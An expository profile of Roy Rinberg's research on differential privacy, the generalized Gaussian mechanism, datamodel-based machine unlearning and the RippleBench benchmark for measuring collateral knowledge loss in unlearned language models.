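# Roy Rinberg's work on machine unlearning, data attribution and AI safety teaching

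## Rinberg's path into AI safety and his work on differential privacy

Roy Rinberg is a PhD student in computer science at Harvard University. He came to AI safety from data privacy, the study of how to learn from a collection of records without exposing the people in it. Much of his research concerns how much a particular piece of data affects a computation's output and how to control that effect, which matters in both fields. The methods in his privacy papers limit the effect in advance by adding random noise, while his later work aims to undo it after training. Attribute-to-Delete is a method for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, and *RippleBench* (2025) measures what else a language model loses when its developers remove a subject from it. He also helped run CS 2881r, Harvard's first course on AI safety.

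Rinberg lists in his curriculum vitae a degree in computer science and physics from New York University (2014 to 2018), then three years as a software engineer at Ouster, a lidar startup, where he worked on collision avoidance. In 2021 he began a master's degree at Columbia University under Rachel Cummings and Steven Bellovin and turned to privacy research. He spent the summer of 2022 at the Vector Institute in Toronto with Nicolas Papernot, who co-invented a private training method that Rinberg later tested. In 2023 he was an intern at OpenDP, which builds open-source privacy software. On OpenDP's *Roy Rinberg* page, he describes his field as trustworthy machine learning, and "primarily" data privacy.

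He started at Harvard in August 2023. The *Roy Rinberg* page on computer scientist Salil Vadhan's Harvard University site lists Vadhan and Seth Neel as his advisers. The Harvard Machine Learning Foundations Group lists Rinberg among its PhD students and Boaz Barak, who taught CS 2881r, among several faculty members. Rinberg has also been a fellow at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), an AI safety research program. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists both MATS and Harvard as his affiliations. The paper is about protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft.

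### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Anyone who already knows which of the other patients have it can subtract to learn the last patient's diagnosis, even if no names are published. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses this by adding randomness to published results, so that they would be much the same with or without any one person's record.

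The definition compares two neighboring datasets, D and D′, which differ in a single record. Let M be the randomized computation and S any set of possible outputs. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With δ = 0, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbor.

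In the hospital example, 100 patients have the disease, or 99 if one of them is not in the data. One person can change a count by at most 1. This maximum change is the count's *sensitivity*, and the noise has to be big enough to hide it. The hospital draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At scale b, its density at x is (1/(2b))·e^(−|x|/b). Setting b to the sensitivity divided by ε gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy, so for this count a scale of 1 gives ε = 1.

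The chance that the hospital publishes a figure of 101 or more is about 18.4 percent with the patient in the data and 6.8 percent without. The ratio between the two is e, about 2.72, the highest for any set of outcomes. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the patient was in the data can be at most 73 percent sure after seeing the figure. The published figure is off by one patient on average. Lowering ε to 0.1 would limit the ratio to 1.11 but raise the average error to ten patients.

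Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, needs the δ. If the hospital used it with standard deviation s, the density ratio at a published figure y would be exp((y − 99.5)/s²), which grows without limit as y grows. Very high figures would give the patient away, but δ allows for them because they are very rare. Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single count. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.8, compared with 1.4 for the Laplace noise above.

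The comparison changes when the output has many parts, because Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the changes in all the parts, while Gaussian noise only has to be scaled to their Euclidean length. If one person's data shifts each of a million model parameters by 0.001, the sum is 1,000 and the length is 1. This is a large part of why private machine learning mostly uses Gaussian noise.

### The generalized Gaussian mechanism

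Laplace and Gaussian noise are two points on a continuous scale, and it is fair to wonder whether some other point would do better. Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, a paper of June 2025, went looking. They took up a family of noise distributions that Fang Liu had proposed for privacy in 2019, with density proportional to

exp(−(|x|/σ)^β)

Here σ sets the width and β the shape, with β = 1 giving Laplace noise and β = 2 giving Gaussian. The tails thin out quickly as β rises. At a distance of 3σ, the density is 5 percent of its peak for β = 1 and about 0.01 percent for β = 2. Thinner tails mean fewer large errors, but they also make an unusual output more revealing, so σ has to increase to keep the same guarantee.

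Rinberg and colleagues first prove that the whole family satisfies the definition of differential privacy, with a finite ε for every β of at least 1, every σ and every δ above zero. The proof compares the noise distribution with a copy shifted by the sensitivity, using the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio between two densities. The integrand in this average shrinks quickly enough in both tails for the integral to be finite. A known conversion rule then turns the finite Rényi divergence into an (ε, δ) guarantee.

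This shows that some ε exists but doesn't give its value. That can be calculated with a *privacy accountant*, a procedure for adding up the privacy loss of a long computation. The loss for a given output is the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is on one dataset than on its neighbor. In the hospital example it never exceeds 1. Since the output is random, the loss is random too, and the losses of successive steps add. An existing accountant by Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz computes the distribution of the total loss, and from it the δ that goes with each ε, but it requires the distribution of the loss at every step. For most values of β, that distribution has no convenient formula.

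So Rinberg and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw millions of noise values Z, compute (|Z − Δ|^β − |Z|^β)/σ^β for each, where Δ is the sensitivity, and sort the results into a histogram. They then combine the histograms of all the steps and prove a bound on the error that the sampling adds. The method should also work for other kinds of noise that are hard to analyze by hand, and it may be the most reusable part of the paper.

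According to the paper, when β is between 1 and 2, each of the millions of samples needs only a single number, even for a network with a million parameters, if sensitivity is measured with a norm that has the same exponent β. Above 2, the computation depends on the number of parameters and becomes infeasible for neural networks. An earlier version claimed that a single number was enough for every β, until Matthew Joseph pointed out the mistake.

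### Tests on PATE and DP-SGD

The experiments cover two standard ways of training a model privately. In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), the developer splits the private data into separate parts, with each person's data in only one, and trains a "teacher" model on each part. The teachers vote on labels for a set of public, unlabeled examples. The developer adds noise to the vote counts and keeps only the winning label for each example, then trains a "student" model only on the public examples with these labels. Because each person's data can affect only one teacher, moderate noise is enough to hide its influence.

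Because the privacy loss from a vote does not depend on the number of possible labels, Rinberg and colleagues could test PATE over a wider range of β, using 20 values from 1 to 4. They reused 10,000 sets of votes by 250 teachers from the original PATE experiments for each of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). At equal privacy, label accuracy was roughly the same for all β from 1 to 2.5 and slightly lower above that. They also simulated votes and measured how often the true winner still won after noise was added. Values near 2 did best. With only two labels, a β slightly below 2 beat Gaussian noise, and with 25 labels the best value moved closer to 2.

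DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) puts the noise into training itself. At each step the algorithm

1. picks a random batch of training examples;
2. computes for each example the gradient, the change to the parameters that would most reduce the model's error on it;
3. shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, so that no example can pull too hard;
4. adds up the gradients, adds noise, and updates the model with the result.

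Rinberg and colleagues swapped in the generalized noise and measured the length of gradients with the matching norm. They tried β = 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2 on four datasets: CIFAR-10 (60,000 small color images in ten classes), SVHN, the Adult dataset (a table with a yes-or-no classification task) and IMDB film reviews. The largest model had about a million parameters. For CIFAR-10 the paper gives exact test accuracies, in percent:

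| Training method and accountant | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DP-SGD, older Rényi accountant | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary DP-SGD, newer accountant | 63.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Generalized noise with the best β, newer accountant | 63.7 | 67.7 | 69.4 |

The best β was 2 in all three columns. At that value the generalized algorithm is ordinary DP-SGD, so the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between the last two rows come from tuning and chance. The newer privacy accountant mattered more than the shape of the noise, adding 3.2 points by itself at ε = 1. Gaussian noise also did as well as or better than the alternatives on the other three datasets, though the effect of β was weak throughout.

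Rinberg and colleagues call this a negative result, but it is useful because it gives developers of private models a reason to leave β at 2. They already have to tune the learning rate, the gradient limit and the amount of noise, and each extra setting multiplies the number of training runs. Within the range from β = 1 to β = 2, the field also does not seem to have lost accuracy by settling on Gaussian noise, even if it did so because the mathematics is convenient.

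The evidence is weaker for values of β above 2. In the DP-SGD experiments, the best value is at the top of the tested range, which stops there because the privacy accounting does not extend further. A peak in the middle would have been more convincing, and the paper notes that a larger β might do better. The slight decline above 2.5 in PATE is some evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because picking the winner of a vote is a different task from averaging gradients. The results for values below 2 are not settled either, because drawing the noise for all parameters jointly, instead of separately for each, might improve accuracy at the same level of privacy.

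Besides accuracy, people want noise that produces few outliers. The US Census Bureau and the inventors of PATE both gave fear of outliers as a main reason for choosing Gaussian noise over Laplace. Rinberg and colleagues find settings in which another value of β produces fewer outliers than either Gaussian or Laplace noise at the same level of privacy.

Rinberg had worked on both training methods before. ML Anthology lists *Have It Your Way*, a 2023 conference paper by Franziska Boenisch, Rinberg and three others on individual privacy budgets in DP-SGD. The usual guarantee sets one ε for everyone in the dataset, although some people mind exposure much more than others. Individual budgets let ε differ from person to person. A companion paper from the same year applied individual budgets to PATE.

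### From private datasets to large language models

*When is Differentially Private Finetuning Actually Private?* (Rinberg and Pawelczyk, 2024) considers a developer who fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on a private dataset. The privacy guarantee covers only that dataset, not what the model can infer from its earlier training. A small ε is therefore less reassuring when the model has already been trained on much of the internet.

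Differential privacy was never meant to cover such inferences. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums, but this doesn't count as a privacy breach because it would have happened whether or not the smoker took part. Rinberg and Pawelczyk see a problem here because people decide what to reveal by guessing what others already know. Many women report a change in taste during pregnancy, so a very observant colleague could in theory spot a pregnancy from someone's snacks. People have a rough idea of what their colleagues might notice, but hardly anyone has a comparable idea of what a language model has learned. A model's capability also matters. In tests they cite, GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its training data more often than the weaker GPT-3.5 in most settings.

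They therefore want developers to report, alongside ε, how similar the private data is to the original training data and how easily an attacker can extract information from the model. How to measure either is an open problem. They sketch an experiment with models of several sizes and private datasets of varying similarity, but have not run it in the paper. Rinberg and Pawelczyk write that they increasingly believe differential privacy to be "the wrong notion" for a world so full of background information. That seems stronger than their argument requires, since they also say that the guarantee keeps its meaning when the private data is unlike anything in the model's original training data.

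Rinberg has also written more recently about ways to control what information leaves a computation. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Auditor in a box: tools for third party auditing*, he argues that parties who do not trust each other, such as an AI company and its auditor, could replace a human go-between with an openly available language model running in a sealed-off part of a processor. Both sides would sign the exact program in advance and send in their private data, and each would get back only the agreed output, which could be as little as a yes or a no. The scheme's reliability depends on the hardware and the model, and Rinberg expects the trust needed in each to vary widely, from two acquaintances comparing notes to two countries checking a treaty.

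## Deleting training data by predicting the retrained model

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one person, but it must be set up before training begins. Developers often find out only after training that they should not have used some of their data, for example because it is private, copyrighted or wrong. Retraining a large model without that data is very expensive. Data unlearning means changing the existing model so that it behaves like the retrained one, at a fraction of the cost. It starts from particular training examples, whereas knowledge unlearning aims to remove a whole subject.

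In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) proposed deleting training data in two steps. A developer first predicts what a model retrained without that data would output, then fine-tunes the existing model to give those outputs. Rinberg is one of four authors who contributed equally, and his adviser, Seth Neel, is also a co-author. Georgiev and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

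### What counts as deletion

Let S be the full training dataset, S_F the forget set (the examples to delete) and S_R the retain set (the rest). The training algorithm A starts from random parameters and sees the examples in random order, so A(S_R) is a distribution over possible models. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model and the forget set. It is *exact* if U(A(S), S_F) has the same distribution as A(S_R) for every forget set.

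Exact unlearning is usually too much to ask of a neural network. Approximate, or (ε, δ)-unlearning, which Neel and two co-authors defined in 2021, requires for every forget set and every set O of possible models that

Pr[U(A(S), S_F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S_R) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(S_R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S), S_F) ∈ O] + δ

This definition is deliberately similar to differential privacy, which compares one computation on two neighboring datasets. Here the comparison is between unlearning and retraining, and the definition needs both lines because these are different procedures. A model trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy already meets the requirement for any single record without unlearning, since leaving the record out would hardly have changed the result. However, training this way lowers accuracy, and the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. Other methods with guarantees for neural networks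 also tend to reduce accuracy or require changes to the original training, so most researchers use methods without guarantees and test them by experiment.

### The missing targets problem

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures its error on the training examples. Many unlearning methods use *gradient ascent* to raise the loss on the forget set step by step, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the rest of what the model learned. The loss on each forgotten example should stop rising when it matches the loss the retrained model would have on that example, but the developer doesn't know that number without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem.

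The right stopping point also differs from example to example. In a plain-language post on the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that has to forget the Harry Potter books. A model that had never seen the books could still predict a sentence like "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more" fairly well from other novels, so the loss on it should barely rise. The loss on a passage full of invented spells should rise a lot. In image experiments with SCRUB, then the strongest method in demanding tests, Georgiev and colleagues show that different images reached their targets at different times and then overshot them, so no single stopping time suited them all.

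Later studies support this. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) retrained a fine-tuned Llama 2 model without the forget set and found that the probabilities it gave to the forgotten answers varied widely. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tried many settings for gradient ascent on image classifiers, and most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it.

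When the forget set is chosen at random, the retrained model should do about as well on it as on any other examples it has never seen. Unlearning therefore shouldn't aim to raise the loss on those examples much. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the retrained model's accuracy on n such examples differs from its test accuracy by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, that is about 1.3 percent, so a model that does much worse on the forget set than on test data is almost certainly not what retraining would have produced.

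### Predicting the missing targets

If the developer knew the outputs of the retrained model, which the paper calls the oracle, on some examples, they could train the existing model to match them. *Oracle matching* does this by fine-tuning on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, minimizing the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Each example therefore has its own target. The updates shrink as the model's outputs approach their targets and reverse direction if the outputs pass them, so overshooting is rare and it matters much less when training stops.

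To estimate the targets without retraining, Georgiev and colleagues turn to data attribution, the study of how a model's outputs depend on particular training examples. They use *datamodels*, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts the output on one input x from the set of examples in the training data. The linear version gives each training example i a coefficient β_i(x) and adds up the coefficients of the examples present in a training set S′:

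f̂_x(S′) = β₀ + Σ β_i(x), summed over i in S′

To find the coefficients for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Let y_j be the output of model j on x, and v_j a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples model j saw. Sparse linear regression then picks the coefficients w that minimize

(1/m) · Σ (w · v_j − y_j)² + λ · Σ |w_i|

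where m is the number of models. Since every example is in about half of the subsets, its coefficient is roughly the average output of the models that saw it minus the average of those that didn't. The λ term pushes small coefficients to zero, which is reasonable because most images have little to do with any given prediction. The same 20,000 models serve for every input, but each input needs its own regression, and so does each class that the model can choose.

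Deleting data is now a matter of subtraction. If θ is the existing model and f_x(θ) its output on x, the predicted output of the retrained model is

h(x) = f_x(θ) − Σ β_i(x), summed over i in the forget set

Suppose a model's output on an image is 4.0, and the forget set has two examples, the image itself with a coefficient of 1.5 and a similar image with a coefficient of 0.8. The target is 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 1.7. When fine-tuning starts, the squared error is (4.0 − 1.7)² = 5.29, and the model's output moves down. If the output dropped to 1.2, the squared error would be 0.25 and the next step would move the output back up, whereas gradient ascent would keep pushing it down.

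*Datamodel matching*, the paper's full method, is oracle matching with h(x) in place of the true outputs. A developer could skip the fine-tuning and serve h(x) directly. That gives good predictions, but every new input would need its own datamodel, and the original model's weights would still contain the deleted data's influence.

### A test that a broken model cannot pass

In U-LiRA, the strongest earlier test, an attacker looks at an unlearned model's output on an example and guesses whether the model unlearned that example or never saw it. If unlearning worked, the attacker is right only half the time. But the attacker also does no better than chance if the model guesses at random or always gives the same output. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could reach a nearly perfect U-LiRA score just by damaging the model enough to cut its accuracy on new images by 20 percent.

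Their own measure, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), compares the unlearned models directly with retrained ones. The margin is a number for how strongly a model favors the correct class over the others. For each example, they compute the margin in 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and sort both sets into 20 bins. If P_b and Q_b are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin b, then

KLoM = Σ P_b · log(P_b / Q_b)

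A score of 0 is perfect. The worst possible score is about 12, because the calculation replaces empty bins with a very small probability. A model that guesses at random scores badly because its margins are very different from those of a working retrained model.

Even two groups of properly retrained models would usually score slightly above zero on KLoM, because each group has only 100 models. KLoM also compares outputs, while the formal definition concerns the models themselves. Other researchers have still used it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used it in their tests of gradient ascent, and *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports KLoM scores for a larger network on CIFAR-100, though with only ten models per distribution.

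### Results on image classifiers

The experiments used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. CIFAR-10 had nine forget sets and Living-17 had three. Some were random, and others were groups of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Georgiev and colleagues compared their method with gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set, SCRUB, partial and full retraining, and doing nothing.

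Oracle matching came close to the retrained models on forgotten, retained and new images, using less than 5 percent of the compute of full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60 percent of that compute to do as well on the forget set. Fine-tuning on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 4 percent of the dataset, was enough for the model to match the retrained models on most other images too. Datamodel matching, which uses predicted outputs instead of true ones, did nearly as well as oracle matching. The gradient-based methods often scored worse than leaving the model unchanged.

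The comparison was generous to the older methods, because Georgiev and colleagues tuned those separately for each forget set and kept the best result, while they fixed most settings of their own method in advance. The accuracy figures show how badly the older methods can fail even so. These are percentages for four of the CIFAR-10 forget sets, with each method at the settings that gave its best forget-set score:

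| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retrained model | Datamodel matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| 100 related images | 88.1 | 82.0 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| 100 related images, another group | 88.3 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| 500 images from two contrasting groups | 10.9 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 89.9 |

In the last row, gradient ascent has reduced the model's accuracy to about chance for ten classes. Datamodel matching is more accurate than retraining in every row. This is a small failure by the paper's standard, since a perfect copy of the retrained model would have the same accuracy. The unlearned model's outputs also still differ noticeably from the retrained model's on a minority of retained and new images. The gap is largest on the retain set, and Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting there.

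Georgiev and colleagues used the datamodels themselves to choose the related images in the CIFAR-10 forget sets, finding the main patterns in the coefficients and picking the images that fitted them best. Datamodels may therefore work especially well for these groups. The Living-17 results reduce this concern somewhat, because two of the forget sets there consist of images from a single original ImageNet class.

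### Why matching works in a simple case

The missing targets problem may not be the only reason matching beats the older methods. To test this, Georgiev and colleagues studied ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of strength λ on large parameters. In this setting, ordinary gradient descent on the retain set always reaches the retrained model eventually, so the missing targets problem does not arise.

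Let X hold all the inputs and X_R the retained ones, and let η be the step size. After t steps from the original model θ_full, the distance to the retrained model θ* is

θ_t − θ* = (I − 2η(X_RᵀX_R + λI))^t (θ_full − θ*) for gradient descent

θ_t − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)^t (θ_full − θ*) for oracle matching

In directions orthogonal to every retained example, X_RᵀX_R contributes nothing, so only the penalty closes the gap. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ηλ, which is slow when λ is small. In a simulation with 100 examples, 400 parameters and five deletions, almost all of the required change lay in these directions, with less than 0.01 percent in directions covered by the retain set. Oracle matching covers the other directions because it includes the forgotten examples. When Georgiev and colleagues left those examples out, oracle matching made almost no progress. With a penalty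 100 times as strong, gradient descent was slightly faster than oracle matching.

With small random batches, which developers use in practice, oracle matching was faster with either penalty. The paper proves that oracle matching's expected squared error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, t, while that of gradient descent shrinks no faster than 1/t². Once oracle matching reaches the retrained model, every example already has its target output, so no batch moves the parameters away. In gradient descent, the gradients from different examples cancel only on average, so each batch moves the parameters again. The theorem assumes perfect targets, so it doesn't cover errors in the datamodels.

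### What the coefficients reveal

A datamodel has one coefficient per training example, showing how much a prediction depends on that example. For an image in the training set, the largest coefficient is usually the image's own, which researchers call its memorization score. If these scores were enough, a developer could ignore tens of thousands of other coefficients per image.

Memorization scores alone are enough for random forget sets, because two random images are rarely closely related. For groups of related images, using only these scores made the predictions clearly worse, and scaling them all up or down did not fix it. In the invented example above, the image's own coefficient would give a target of 2.5 instead of 1.7, because it leaves out the support from the similar image. Real deletion requests will often cover related examples, such as all the photos of one person, so the links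 between examples matter in practice.

Someone inspecting a model might also want to know which data a prediction depends on, but the paper uses this information only for deletion. Rinberg's separate proposal for AI auditing, which uses a sealed-off language model as a go-between, does not rely on datamodels.

### The cost of the datamodels

The figure of under 5 percent covers only the fine-tuning, not the 20,000 models needed to estimate the datamodels. This is the main objection to the method. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues credit the method with good unlearning quality but raise the same concern about scale.

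Georgiev and colleagues answer that the developer does this training only once and can then delete many different forget sets, and that other unlearning papers also don't count such preparation. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training 20,000 models on half the data takes about as much compute as 10,000 full trainings. If each deletion then saves 95 percent of a full training, the developer recovers that compute after about 10,500 deletions.

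Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of models from 1,000 to 40,000. With more models, the datamodels kept getting better at predicting the effect of random changes to the training set, but the gains in KLoM started to level off. They report that 1,000 models are enough for effective unlearning, which would lower the break-even point to about 530 deletions.

TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, estimates the coefficients from the gradients of a modest number of trained models. It took about a thousandth of the compute the regression did, so a developer might start saving compute after about eleven deletions. Unlearning with TRAK was worse than with the full datamodels but clearly better than with the older methods. TRAK is therefore the more convincing option for practical use, although Georgiev and colleagues note that even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about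 as much compute as training the original model.

The paper tests only one deletion at a time, which weakens the argument that the computation for estimating datamodels is spread over many deletions. A developer could apply the method repeatedly, but the model might drift so far from the original that the datamodels no longer fit it. If the developer had to re-estimate them every few hundred requests, the full version might never save more computation than it uses.

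### Language models

Georgiev and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers with few classes. A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word pieces, and a direct extension of the method would have to estimate the training data's effect on each one. They expect that applying the method to language models will need new techniques.

Lu and colleagues consider existing attribution methods, including datamodels, to require too much computation for unlearning in language models. They instead train a small classifier to predict which of several contributors to the fine-tuning data a piece of text most likely came from. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the language model for answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the owner who wants their data deleted. The target attribution score is zero for every example.

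In one example, the question was about a made-up author. The original model's answer scored 0.9998, the retrained model's answer 0.0061 and a string of repeated words 0.2824. Gradient ascent would have favored the repeated words because they had the lowest probability. The method balanced forgetting and general performance better than earlier methods. But the classifier measures whether a text resembles an owner's data, not whether the data influenced the text. A retrained model could write a sentence like the one about telephone calls without ever having seen Harry Potter.

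*Revisiting the past*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that uses copies of the language model saved earlier in training, rather than attribution scores, to estimate and counteract the effect of the unwanted data. The paper reports that the method often beat existing ones.

The order of training also complicates unlearning, since developers usually train language models in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each model. The effect on math accuracy varied by more than 20 percent depending on the order. They also proved that, for linear models, gradient ascent makes two models with different training histories diverge exponentially, so the two cannot both end up close to the retrained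 model.

Their result covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so it doesn't apply to datamodel matching. Datamodels should in principle handle the problem, because they predict the outcome of the developer's whole training procedure, including its order. But the developer would have to repeat that procedure many times, which again takes a lot of computation.

The most serious challenge comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, because it would remain even if the predictions were perfect. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and an oracle on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the oracle's on both languages. When they trained both models on Korean after that, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster than the oracle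 did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division.

Matching outputs had hidden the ability without removing it from the weights. KLoM compares only outputs, so it would not detect this, although the formal definition of unlearning would rule it out. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may only need the right outputs, but anyone who can fine-tune the model could restore the deleted material. A new model with random initial weights, trained to match the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, but training from scratch requires the computation that unlearning is supposed to avoid. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues partly scrambled an unlearned model's weights and then retrained it to recover its outputs. At its strongest setting, this method was as resistant to relearning as full retraining on filtered data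 and took 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

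## What unlearning can and cannot do for AI safety

Datamodel matching starts from a list of training examples to delete. That list gives data unlearning a definite target, the model retrained without those examples, even if reaching it takes a lot of compute. AI safety usually calls for removing a whole subject from the model, wherever in the training data the model learned it. A developer who worries that a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, has no list of training examples to delete.

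This kind of unlearning, called knowledge unlearning, has no agreed target. A model learns about a dangerous virus from textbooks, research papers and news reports, most of which contain ordinary biology. A developer could aim for a model trained without the relevant documents, but would first have to decide which ones are relevant. If they left out only the most alarming papers, a capable model might work out some of the missing material from the textbooks, but leaving out the textbooks too would make the model of little use to a doctor.

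*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him. Retraining removes particular pieces of data, but a model can learn the idea of Spiderman from many different sources. Rinberg's adviser, Seth Neel, co-wrote the paper.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) rank unlearning tasks by difficulty in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They call removing the effect of specific training examples "relatively straightforward", which is true only by comparison, given how much compute datamodels take. General knowledge that comes from many examples is harder to remove, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, or that combines with other skills, is the hardest. They therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning.

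### Measuring what else a model loses

KLoM needs retrained models to compare with, so researchers mostly test knowledge unlearning by asking the model questions. They typically use one test on the removed subject and another on general knowledge, and hope that only the first score falls. This leaves related subjects untested, so a model could lose much of what it knew about allergies along with virology, and neither test would necessarily show it.

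*RippleBench*, which Rinberg and his co-authors published in December 2025 and later revised, measures these losses. It builds on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP is a proxy because a high score shows knowledge related to weapons, which is not the same as being able to make one. The biology part has 1,273 questions. Rinberg and his co-authors turn these into a much larger test in four stages:

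1. A language model reads each WMDP question and names its topic. The biology questions yield 584 topics, such as anthrax, influenza and gene therapy.
2. WikiRAG, a search system for English Wikipedia, finds the 1,000 articles most similar to each topic.
3. A language model extracts the key facts from each article.
4. A language model writes five multiple-choice questions from those facts, with four options each.

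The procedure produced 352,961 questions on about 70,000 topics. It doesn't require anyone to write questions by hand, so other researchers can use it for any subject they want a model to forget.

WikiRAG represents each article as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists to judge how similar two articles are. The *semantic distance* between a removed topic and an article is the article's position in the search results for that topic. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the results look like this:

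| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (database software), lists of films |

The *knowledge-delta* of a topic t is the accuracy that the model lost on it:

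Δ(t) = accuracy of the original model on t − accuracy of the unlearned model on t

The *ripple effect* is the average knowledge-delta as a function of distance:

R(d) = average of Δ(t) over all pairs of a removed topic s and an article t at distance d from s

If the original model answers 70 percent of the questions on rhinoviruses correctly and the unlearned model 55 percent, the knowledge-delta is 15 points. Ideally R(d) would be large for dangerous topics and zero for everything else, but the formula doesn't define which topics are dangerous.

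Position in the search results roughly measures how far an article is from the topic. Wikipedia has so many articles related to influenza that the 400th result may still be relevant, while even the 50th result for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be only loosely related. Some names also have two meanings, so a search for Agent Orange returns articles about both the herbicide that the US military used and the punk rock band.

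To check the pipeline, Rinberg and his co-authors collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Many of the biology questions were too specialized for these workers, so the study used an easier subset and a second set of questions, which the same pipeline had produced from 100 school topics such as photosynthesis. The table shows the percentage of correct responses:

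| Task | Biology | School topics |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two topics is closer to a third | 61.7 | 43.1 |
| Answer a question with the extracted facts | 75.8 | 71.0 |
| Answer a question without the facts | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Match an article to its topic | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| Match a question to its topic | 95.8 | 84.6 |

The scores in the first row are low partly because workers could also answer "equally related" or "I don't know". They chose correctly 85 to 97 percent of the time when one topic was among the ten closest and the other was far away, but did no better than chance when both were far away. The distances are therefore meaningful in broad bands, but a difference such as that between positions 300 and 600 may mean little. The facts raised people's accuracy on the questions by about 25 points or more.

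### Results for eight unlearning methods

Rinberg and his co-authors tested eight unlearned versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Other researchers had already published these versions, each made with a different method. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) is a version of gradient ascent. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, so that dangerous text produces something close to noise. Representation Rerouting pushes the activations in unrelated directions. RMU+LAT, RepNoise and PB&J also work on activations. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains it to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge.

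All eight methods lost the most accuracy on topics close to the removed ones. GradDiff and TAR dropped more than 25 percent below the original model near the target and also lost a lot of accuracy on distant topics. Representation Rerouting and PB&J lost less near the target and came close to the original model's accuracy on distant topics. In general, the methods that removed more of the target also did more damage elsewhere, and no method was clearly best.

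The results also depended on when unlearning stopped. Over eight successive saved versions, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's fell and then partly recovered. GradDiff's also recovered somewhat after a sharp initial decline. A ranking based on one saved version of each method could therefore change with the stopping point.

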